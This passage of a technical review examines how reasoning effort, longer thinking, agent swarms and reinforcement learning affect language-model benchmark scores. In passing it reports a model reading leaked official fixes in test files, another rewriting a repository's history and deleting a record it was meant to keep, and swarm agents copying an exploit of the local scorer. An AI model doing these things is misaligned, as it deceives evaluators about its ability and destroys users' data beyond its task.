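On longer tasks, scores rose less consistently with more thinking. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" effort but 73 at "xhigh", the next level up. At "xhigh", it solved five tasks it had failed at "high" but failed eight it had solved. Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 72 tasks at "high" to 65 at "max".

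Chance can produce such reversals, because Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve the task at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. If each of the 13 tasks where Sol's result changed was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

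Another analysis covered 113 software tasks, with four runs at each setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at "high" and 85 at "xhigh". It solved 12 only at "high" and 7 only at "xhigh". By the same calculation, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The evidence that the top setting makes these models worse at software is therefore weak, but the results suggest that moving from "high" to "xhigh" often improves results very little.

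A benchmark's rules can also lower scores at high effort. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task, which a slower run is more likely to hit. On SWE-Bench Pro, any run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure, even if its code passed the tests.

Leaked answers can make extra thinking look more useful than it is. Sol's score on 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 61.4% at "low" effort to 77.3% at "xhigh". But the test files contained each project's later history, including the official fix, which Sol read on 16% of tasks at "low" and 75% at "xhigh". When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings.

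*CaveBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what is happening in a physical system from images, shows a clearer decline. On the same 200 questions, raising the effort from low to high lifted Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but cut Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16. Even Sol got worse on some kinds of apparatus. With ten questions on each kind, its correct answers rose from 4 to 10 on driven pendulums but fell from 7 to 5 on stress patterns in transparent material. These declines may occur because more effort leads a model to use more details of an image, including some it has misread.

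Higher effort can also help Gemini. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents have to search for the next step of a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both completed more tasks at higher effort.

### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed to have found a level of difficulty beyond which thinking stops helping at all (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., *The Illusion of Thinking*). They tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, within a limit of 64,000 tokens.

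Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking holds the whole model fixed. Thinking made little difference or did harm on small puzzles and helped on medium ones, but both versions scored zero on large ones. A comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models scored zero, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, even though they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method did not help.

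*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which one of its authors says was written mostly by Claude Opus, replied that the tests failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". At about ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks fit within 64,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks do not. The reply also pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, which is enough for five pairs but not for six.

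Both objections hold for the largest puzzles, but neither explains the earliest failures. Claude began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes only 255 moves, and it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. Small slips could explain the Tower of Hanoi failures. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 255 moves without an error only 8% of the time, so its score can collapse without any sudden limit on its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle was harder for the models because they had seen fewer examples of it in training.

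The experiment tested models from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The finding more likely to hold for newer models is that thinking helped most on problems of medium difficulty.

### Difficulty, feedback and recognising a right answer

As the *MarkovScale* model shows, reconsidering can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so it tends to help on hard problems, where most first answers are wrong, and to hurt on easy ones, where most are right. When problems are so hard that a language model can correct almost none of its errors, more thinking does little to improve accuracy.

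On 500 mathematics problems in five grades of difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that the best amount of thinking was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest grade and 7,500 for the hardest.

Feedback can remove the losses, because a model told it has succeeded can stop. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their HLE answers were correct, resubmission added 25 points to the first answer's score, compared with 9 without feedback. Some of that difference comes from extra guesses, since the models often tried a dozen short answers. Feedback didn't clearly change the final success rate on FrontierMath or Terminal-Bench, perhaps because the models could already run code to test their work. AISI likewise found that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work.

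Sun and colleagues simulated a policy of starting at the lowest effort and switching to the highest only if an outside check rejected the result. This did at least as well as a single run at the highest effort for every model on every benchmark, but the policy had the advantage of a second try. On the 113 software tasks, two tries at "xhigh" did better than this policy, with a success rate of 79.9% for Sol against 76.8% for starting low.

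Without outside feedback, the model has to recognise a right answer by itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models' last submissions were correct as often as their best ones, so models that found a working fix kept it. On HealthBench, by contrast, they abandoned good answers.

Higher effort leads models to check more, but they may check the wrong thing. On one Terminal-Bench task, Sol at its highest effort checked its result and concluded that it met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. Sol's low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. It did more checking at maximum effort than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep.

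Choosing among finished answers may be easier than knowing when to stop. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model pick the best of a run's submissions. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of the score that would otherwise have been lost.

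## Can a model benefit from more thinking than it was trained to do?

A model's score may level off because the model was never trained to think for longer, even if the base model could support more thinking. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two cases. In the first, extra thinking helps only up to the amount of compute per task used in training, so a model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens would gain nothing from extending them to a million. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, the model keeps improving past that amount.

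### Measuring extrapolation

Tillman sets the threshold at N, the amount of compute per task for which tasks that each used N or less account for 99% of all training compute. Tillman doesn't use the longest training task as the threshold because a model learns little from one unusual task.

This percentile weights each task by its compute. Suppose every training task uses 10¹⁷ FLOP except one, which uses 10²¹. With a million ordinary tasks, the exception uses just under 1% of the total compute, so N is 10¹⁷. With only 100,000 ordinary tasks, it uses 9%, and N is 10²¹. A very long task therefore raises N unless the rest of the training uses enough compute.

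Tillman proposes two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with the gains that earlier results would predict. If f is a curve fitted to the model's performance up to N, then its performance with a larger amount of compute, C, is

f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose N corresponds to 100,000 tokens, the model scores 60% there, and f rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At a million tokens, f predicts 70%. If the model scores 65%, p is 0.5. At ten million tokens, f predicts 80%. If the model reaches 66% there, p falls to 0.3, and if it never improves again, the ceiling is 100.

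Tillman expects p to fall as compute rises far beyond N, but thinks many methods will have no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N. The test, rather than the model, can also cause a low p. A log-linear f eventually predicts scores above 100%, so p must fall as a model approaches a perfect score.

### From early to recent reasoning models

Tillman believes that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not benefit from more thinking than they were trained to do, and that laboratories began to overcome this limit only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. The evidence is clearest for early open models. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training limits. The models gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Pretraining typically prepares a model for texts two to four times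 as long as the attempts in its reasoning training, so the base model's length limit does not explain this plateau. R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, which fits the same account.

For recent models the evidence is indirect. The AI Security Institute found ten models still improving on hacking exercises at 50 million tokens. That would be extrapolation if their training tasks rarely used so much, but the newer models may have been trained on longer tasks, and laboratories don't publish how much compute they use per training task. Without that figure, nobody outside a laboratory can calculate a commercial model's ceiling or slope. Tillman adds that extrapolation makes it much harder to test for dangerous capabilities, since a model may be able to do more when given a larger budget than the testers used.

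Ordinary RL discourages a model from reasoning past the length limit used in training. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that only attempts that finish within the limit can earn a reward, so the model learns to stop before reaching it. If the model does continue, it has to build on a longer text than any it saw in training, and it often becomes repetitive. A developer could raise the limit, but RL on long attempts takes much more compute and is less effective, and the next set of problems may need even longer attempts.

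### Chaining attempts and checks

Setlur and colleagues argue that longer thinking helps when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. It can then propose an answer, check it and try again. If it always identifies a right answer when it produces one, its chance of success rises with each extra attempt, as pass@k does. Extra attempts help little if the model can't identify which one is right.

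To test this, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on two tasks. One was the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Solutions to this game are much easier to check than to find. The other was multiplying long numbers without tools, and the model had little ability to check its work on this task. The Countdown model kept improving at 8 to 16 times its training length, but the multiplication model gained at most 2 points from 16 times as much thinking.

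Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the same Llama model on correct multiplications that included checks of intermediate steps, and repeated the RL. This time longer thinking helped. The original plateau had come from a missing skill, which the model could acquire without more pretraining. But the model learned the skill from examples written by a larger reasoning model and did not discover it by itself.

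The full e3 method also depends on learning from failure. RL makes the tokens of a failed attempt less probable, which shifts the model towards longer attempts with more checking. When Setlur and colleagues removed learning from failed attempts, the model's answers became less varied, and at larger budgets more of them ended in repeated text. Imitating correct solutions lacks this benefit because it trains a model to finish within the length of its examples.

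The last part of the method matches the difficulty of the problems to the length limit. Training on hard problems with a short limit makes a model commit to an answer too early, while very long limits make RL unstable. At each stage, the developer chooses the shortest limit at which the model can finish most of its attempts and would still benefit from a longer one.

With this method, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Its performance kept improving when it was given up to 32,000 tokens. That is a modest extension, and outputs of this length may not be new to the model. Setlur and colleagues mention in a footnote that Qwen's developers had used outputs of up to 32,000 tokens in post-training.

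### Reasoning from summaries

Reasoning Cache goes much further by never letting a single stretch of reasoning get too long. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The model reasons about the problem within a fixed token limit.
2. It summarises that reasoning in one or two paragraphs.
3. The program discards the reasoning and keeps the summary.
4. The model starts again from the problem and the summary, and its next summary combines the old one with the new reasoning.

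In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model must find distinct square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. The first summary lists 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784 as satisfying the condition, and the second round begins by checking this set. The model can refine an earlier answer, extend it or start over, and no round exceeds the length it was trained on.

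The method works because models are often more likely to answer correctly when given a summary of an earlier attempt than when starting from scratch. Even without special training, the method kept improving results well beyond 16,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues then used RL to strengthen this ability. They stored summaries from earlier rounds and trained the model to continue from them, so that it could learn to extend a long reasoning process without generating all of it each time.

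They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model. They call it their base model, although after pretraining it had already been trained to follow instructions. They tested the resulting model on HMMT, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems.

| Method and test | Starting model | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Result of the extra length |
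|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3, AIME and HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | 16,000 | 32,000 | Consistent improvement |
| Reasoning Cache, HMMT November 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16,000 | 512,000 | 40% to nearly 70% |
| Reasoning Cache, IMO-AnswerBench | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16,000 | 256,000 | 41% to 58% |

Reasoning Cache gains roughly 20 points on HMMT and 14 on IMO-AnswerBench for each tenfold increase in tokens. According to Wu and colleagues, models trained with earlier methods usually stopped improving at three to four times the training length, whereas the HMMT test went to 32 times. That ratio depends on what counts as the training length, because each practice attempt was short but some began from summaries of work that had already taken many thousands of tokens.

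*QED-Nano* (2026) applied Reasoning Cache to a small model for proving theorems. In testing, the model trained with Reasoning Cache did about as well within a single round as one trained with ordinary RL, so any advantage has to come from the later rounds.

Context compaction, which kept AISI's long agent runs going, also replaces earlier work with a summary. Reasoning Cache trains a model to work from summaries, but an agent system can apply compaction to any model that has already been trained.

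Summaries lose information in both cases. The summary in the squares example mentions "extensive trials" of other combinations, but a paragraph or two can't list them all, so the next round may repeat some. If a summary states a false conclusion, the model can no longer look up the reasoning behind it and has to redo that reasoning. If a run levels off after compaction, the summary may have left out something the model needed, and the model might have solved the problem with its full notes.

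### Dividing the work among many agents

A developer can also go beyond the training length by adding agents. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its programming software, named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. OpenAI set a far larger swarm of about 10,000 agents to work on one problem in 2026, according to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026).

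Toby Ord's post *Swarm Scaling*, summarised in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), compares adding more agents with giving one agent more tokens. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match a single agent. Each used half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord considers this speed the main reason to use a swarm.

Running ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Ord writes this token multiplier as 10^λ, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people in larger teams also get in each other's way. If the same λ held for larger swarms, running 100 times as many agents would help as much as giving one agent 9 to 25 times as many tokens. For a model that gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in its own tokens, a tenfold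 increase in agents would add 5 to 7 points. On such a log-linear curve, λ has the same effect as Tillman's slope p.

Clark is more optimistic and suggests that returns could improve as developers learn to make agents coordinate. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) describes efforts to train agents to communicate, and notes that adding agents also changes each agent's context and budget. Comparing one agent with many therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents.

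Some work is hard to divide among agents. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where a step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. If a task has 100 equal steps and its longest chain of dependent steps is 20, no number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast as one. The path puzzle that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied is an extreme case, since almost every lookup depends on the previous one.

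Swarms also have the problem with summaries. Agents in a large swarm can't read everything the others have written, so they have to rely on summaries of each other's work, just as a single agent that runs out of room in its context window has to rely on a summary of its own earlier work.

Whether agents level off can depend on how they share their work. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) gave 32 coding agents a hard optimisation problem and changed only which agents could see each other's programs and scores. When every agent could see everything, the agents copied the best program available, even though its lead was small. More than half of them were soon working on versions of the same program, and the swarm's score on a hidden test levelled off. When each agent could see only three or six others, the swarm kept working on several approaches and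 kept improving. After the fully connected swarms had stalled, the sparsely connected ones gained 5 to 16 times more than they did on the hidden test.

Under full visibility, once one agent found a way to exploit the local scoring program, nearly all the others copied it, and over 90% of the resulting gains disappeared on the hidden test. The early convergence still appeared when Bakker prevented this exploitation. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Bakker ran each arrangement only three or four times, as every agent wrote about a million tokens.

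AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model about five to ten times as many tokens. This suggests that, on tasks they can complete, models gain about as much from extra tokens as people gain from extra time. But AISI included only successful runs, so the finding leaves out tasks on which extra tokens never led to a solution.

### When is the base model the limit?

These experiments suggest that a plateau may not be the base model's limit. Wu and colleagues raised a small model's HMMT score by almost 30 points through longer thinking, with no further pretraining. Bakker's swarms used the same model and the same number of agents, but one arrangement levelled off while another kept improving. In both cases, anyone who stopped testing at the first plateau would have underestimated the model's limit.

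Extrapolation can delay a plateau without removing it. If a model has no chance of finding a necessary step, more rounds or more agents won't solve the problem. The base model may also limit extrapolation indirectly, through how well it checks answers, follows instructions and uses summaries. The multiplication experiment shows that later training can supply at least one of these skills. But e3 and Reasoning Cache both got their main results with small models, and larger models may already have more of the skills the training taught.

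The limit probably also depends on the subject. Tillman expects higher ceilings in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward, than in areas where progress is hard to judge. AISI's results fit this expectation. Scores rose for longest on hacking and levelled off early on medical advice. But the skill can carry over between subjects. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but with 256,000 tokens it also did substantially better than its starting model on FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning.

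## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only bring out what the base model has?

Longer reasoning won't help a model that has no chance of finding a necessary step. RL might help by teaching the model something new, or it might only make the model more likely to use solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. In that second case, the base model sets a limit that longer reasoning cannot pass, and raising that limit takes more pretraining or help from a stronger model.

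The suspicion arises because, as explained earlier, a model learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a problem is useful. If the model makes G independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, training learns from the group only when it contains both a success and a failure. The chance of that is

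1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With 16 attempts per problem, as in DeepSeek's training, the chance of at least one correct answer is 81% when the model's success rate per attempt (p) is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Problems the model rarely solves therefore contribute least to training, even though it could learn the most from them.

This argument treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on easier problems can change how it approaches a hard one until an occasional attempt succeeds, and then the model earns rewards on the hard problem too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, attempted each of 17,000 training problems 64 times. During RL, the model's success rate rose even on the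 problems the base model had never solved. Some of these may have been within the base model's reach, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 64 about half the time.

### The base model overtakes

The best-known evidence for a limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the pass@k of models before and after RL. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, and versions that other researchers had trained by applying RL directly to those models, so the base model was the same in each comparison. They allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

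The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Tests on programming and on questions about images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already received some training after pretraining.

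Yue and colleagues also ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B themselves, training it on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others. After 450 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They concluded that the base model limits what its RL-trained version can do.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did add abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought solved many more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each got. Since the same pretrained network could learn to solve problems that RL had not taught it to, RL was limited by what the model could discover from its own attempts rather than by the network's size.

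Some of the paper's data also don't fully support its conclusion. Yue and colleagues compared six models, each trained with a different RL algorithm. Three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the 821 test problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The RL models' clear losses to the base model came with longer training.

### One success in a thousand

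Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. By this measure the base model can probably solve the problem, but a user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 50%, pass@1,024 rises only from 64% to nearly 100%, even though a user who asks once now has a 50% chance of getting a correct answer.

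Now suppose p starts at one in a million. The base model's pass@1,024 is then 0.1%, and the same rise to 50% looks like a new ability. RL has made a correct solution more probable in both cases, and one counts as "already there" only because of the choice of k. No solution is strictly absent from a base model, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*).

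A long chain of thought can contain many tries at a problem, so longer thinking can turn some of the base model's rare successes into correct answers, provided the model can recognise a correct solution. If each try independently had a 0.001 chance of being correct, the model would succeed about 10% of the time with 100 tries.

When the base model overtakes the RL model as the number of attempts grows, however, RL has made some correct solutions rarer. For example, a test might have two problems, each of which the base model solves 1% of the time. If RL raises one to 90% and lowers the other to 0.01%, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but pass@1,024 falls from almost 100% to 55%. The base model overtakes here even though RL made the model much better at one problem, so overtaking doesn't show that RL taught the model nothing.

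### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing also has a 0.001 chance of being right on each attempt and a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, luck can raise a base model's pass@k. In one problem that Wen and colleagues examined, four points on a hyperbola form a rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, made another mistake about where its diagonals cross, and still got the correct answer, 480.

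Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL version of it, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain of thought three times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the RL version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could solve with correct reasoning within a few tries, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

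The judge is a weak point because it was instructed to flag missing steps as well as errors. It may therefore have rejected sound but terse solutions, which a base model hasn't been trained to avoid. Luck also can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues found it in programming too, where a guess almost never passes every test. They also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25. In a much smaller check on AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems.

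Wen and colleagues also explain how RL can improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed ones do so 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. With DeepSeek's formula, a sound chain gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. Training can fail to do this if a particular flaw often leads to the right answer. Even when it works, it strengthens sound reasoning that the model already produces, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that RL creates new methods.

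### Longer training and broader practice

Another objection is that researchers drew conclusions from short RL runs on a single subject. ProRL (2025), a paper from Nvidia, addresses this with a recipe for prolonged RL. The recipe penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy and periodically resets that copy, which helps the model keep exploring during a long run. ProRL reports that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

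Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a team that includes four of ProRL's developers, later tested the resulting models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. On about 3,400 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some changes are bound to be luck, because a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one test and not in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here there were 3.6 times as many losses. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, so this isn't a test of RL applied directly to a base model.

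The gains were concentrated in particular tasks. The first version of ProRL kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts shown. One was BoxNet, a planning puzzle. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on BoxNet with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which they trained on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell on most mathematics tests, but both rose on BoxNet, even though the model was trained only on mathematics.

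| Task and model | Attempts (k) | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@k before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs, ProRL (Wu, Xuan and colleagues) | 1,024 | 4% to 28% | 40% to 30% |
| Hard graph colouring, ProRL (Wu, Xuan and colleagues) | 2,048 | 12% to 96% | 100% to 100% |
| BoxNet, Qwen3-14B (Cheng and colleagues) | 1,024 | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34% to 51% |

RL raises pass@1 on all three tasks, but the range of problems the model can solve shrinks on one, stays the same on another and grows on the third. The choice of training problems partly determines the outcome. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, the effect of RL on pass@1,024 in a programming test reversed.

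To explain this, they treat a chain of thought as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. RL favours strategies that work on the training problems, which can change what the model solves without teaching it a new strategy. The model stops solving a test problem if training has suppressed the strategy that problem needs. It appears to gain an ability when training promotes a strategy that the base model used too rarely to show up in k attempts.

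Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves the list. Some of these strategies may only look new, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time.

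Other results suggest that the narrowing depends on the training method. *CurveRL* (2026) changes how much weight training gives to different problems. On Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it beat the base model at every number of attempts in nine of ten comparisons. GRPO, the DeepSeek method described earlier, fell below the base model to varying degrees. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL after an imitation stage raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. The direct RL result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because many of their base models needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained versions.

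### A few worked solutions

A developer can also show a model how to solve some of the problems it always fails. Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only some of which were base models. They ran three rounds of the following steps:

1. The model attempts each practice problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it can solve only rarely or not at all.
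2. It learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems.
3. It continues with ordinary RL on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones while still giving enough successes to learn from.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of the 538 problems the starting models had failed became solvable. That count is less reliable than the average because, for one model, it starts from 86 unsolved problems, although the model's published scores imply 53.

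Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, solved only 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. The test may have cut off its chains of thought or failed to recognize correct answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the length limit or to give answers in the expected format.

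The experiment shows that a little outside help may be enough to make hard problems useful for RL, but it doesn't show that RL alone can extend a model's abilities. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting models and with ordinary RL, but not with a model trained only to imitate the worked solutions, so it is unclear how much RL added.

### A strong pull, not a hard ceiling

The base model limits RL most when a question depends on a fact, because a model can sometimes work out a proof it has never seen but usually can't deduce a date of birth it never learned. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL made models much better at recalling facts within 64 attempts, but their lead over the original models narrowed as attempts approached 256. RL had mostly made facts from earlier training easier to retrieve.

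Tools can supply information that the base model lacks. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that could look up information and found that the RL agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the usual pattern. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it found rather than what it searched for. RL had again favoured some of the base model's existing strategies, but combining those strategies with new information let the agent solve problems that the base model could not.

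Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. It describes an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, and then a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. If so, Yue and colleagues' critics and supporters may both be right about different stages of training. The base model still mattered a great deal. After the first stage of RL, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, while a 104-billion-parameter model given the same kind of training scored 65.3%.

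The gains on BoxNet, the results with agents and the discovery phase in Ring-Zero don't fit the view that the base model sets a hard ceiling on what RL can achieve. But RL-trained models lose to their base models at large k, especially in mathematics, too consistently for lucky guesses or short training runs to explain. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that RL pulls a model strongly towards what its base already does, and that going further requires occasional successes to learn from or outside help. A plateau after RL is therefore weak evidence that the base model has reached its limit, because the base may still be able to produce solutions that this particular training made rarer.

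## How much further does more reinforcement learning take the same base model?

RL relies heavily on what the base model can already do, but we can't infer from this how much each further increase in RL would help. A developer can do ten or a hundred times as much RL on the same base model. The resulting model may reason better at a given length, make good use of longer chains of thought, or both.

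### Better thinking and longer thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord separated the gain from RL at equal answer length from the gain from longer answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He plotted its scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and marked the score and answer length of the model it probably started from. The vertical gap between that mark and the line is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

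| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer chains on MATH had up to 30 times as many tokens, which makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

Epoch AI had earlier tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched off and credited RL with about half of the total gain. Even then, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of that half came from longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this, but it still depends on a guess that the starting point was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic improved the base model in between, RL's contribution at equal length would be even smaller.

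RL is responsible for both parts of the gain, because the earlier model had not learned to make good use of chains 30 times as long.

### From OpenAI's charts to a millionfold increase

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the effect of one early round of RL. To estimate what more RL adds, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute, the other against test-time compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but Ord reads each as logarithmic and covering a hundredfold range.

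On that reading, 100 times more thinking raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. The same increase in RL raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord rounds the RL slope to half the thinking slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times more RL, or about 4,300 times more without the rounding.

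A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar slope, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord also finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL. On two other benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this supports the same relationship between RL and tokens only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure. Any improvement to the base model between these releases would also look like a gain from RL.

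To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that 100 times more training improves performance as much as about 1,000 times more thinking.

| Step in the argument | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking needed to go from 20% to 80% | 100× | o1 chart with an unnumbered axis; similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| RL needed to go from 33% to 66% | 100× | o1 chart with an unnumbered axis |
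| RL needed to go from 20% to 80% | 10,000× | Extension of the same line; o3 launch chart |
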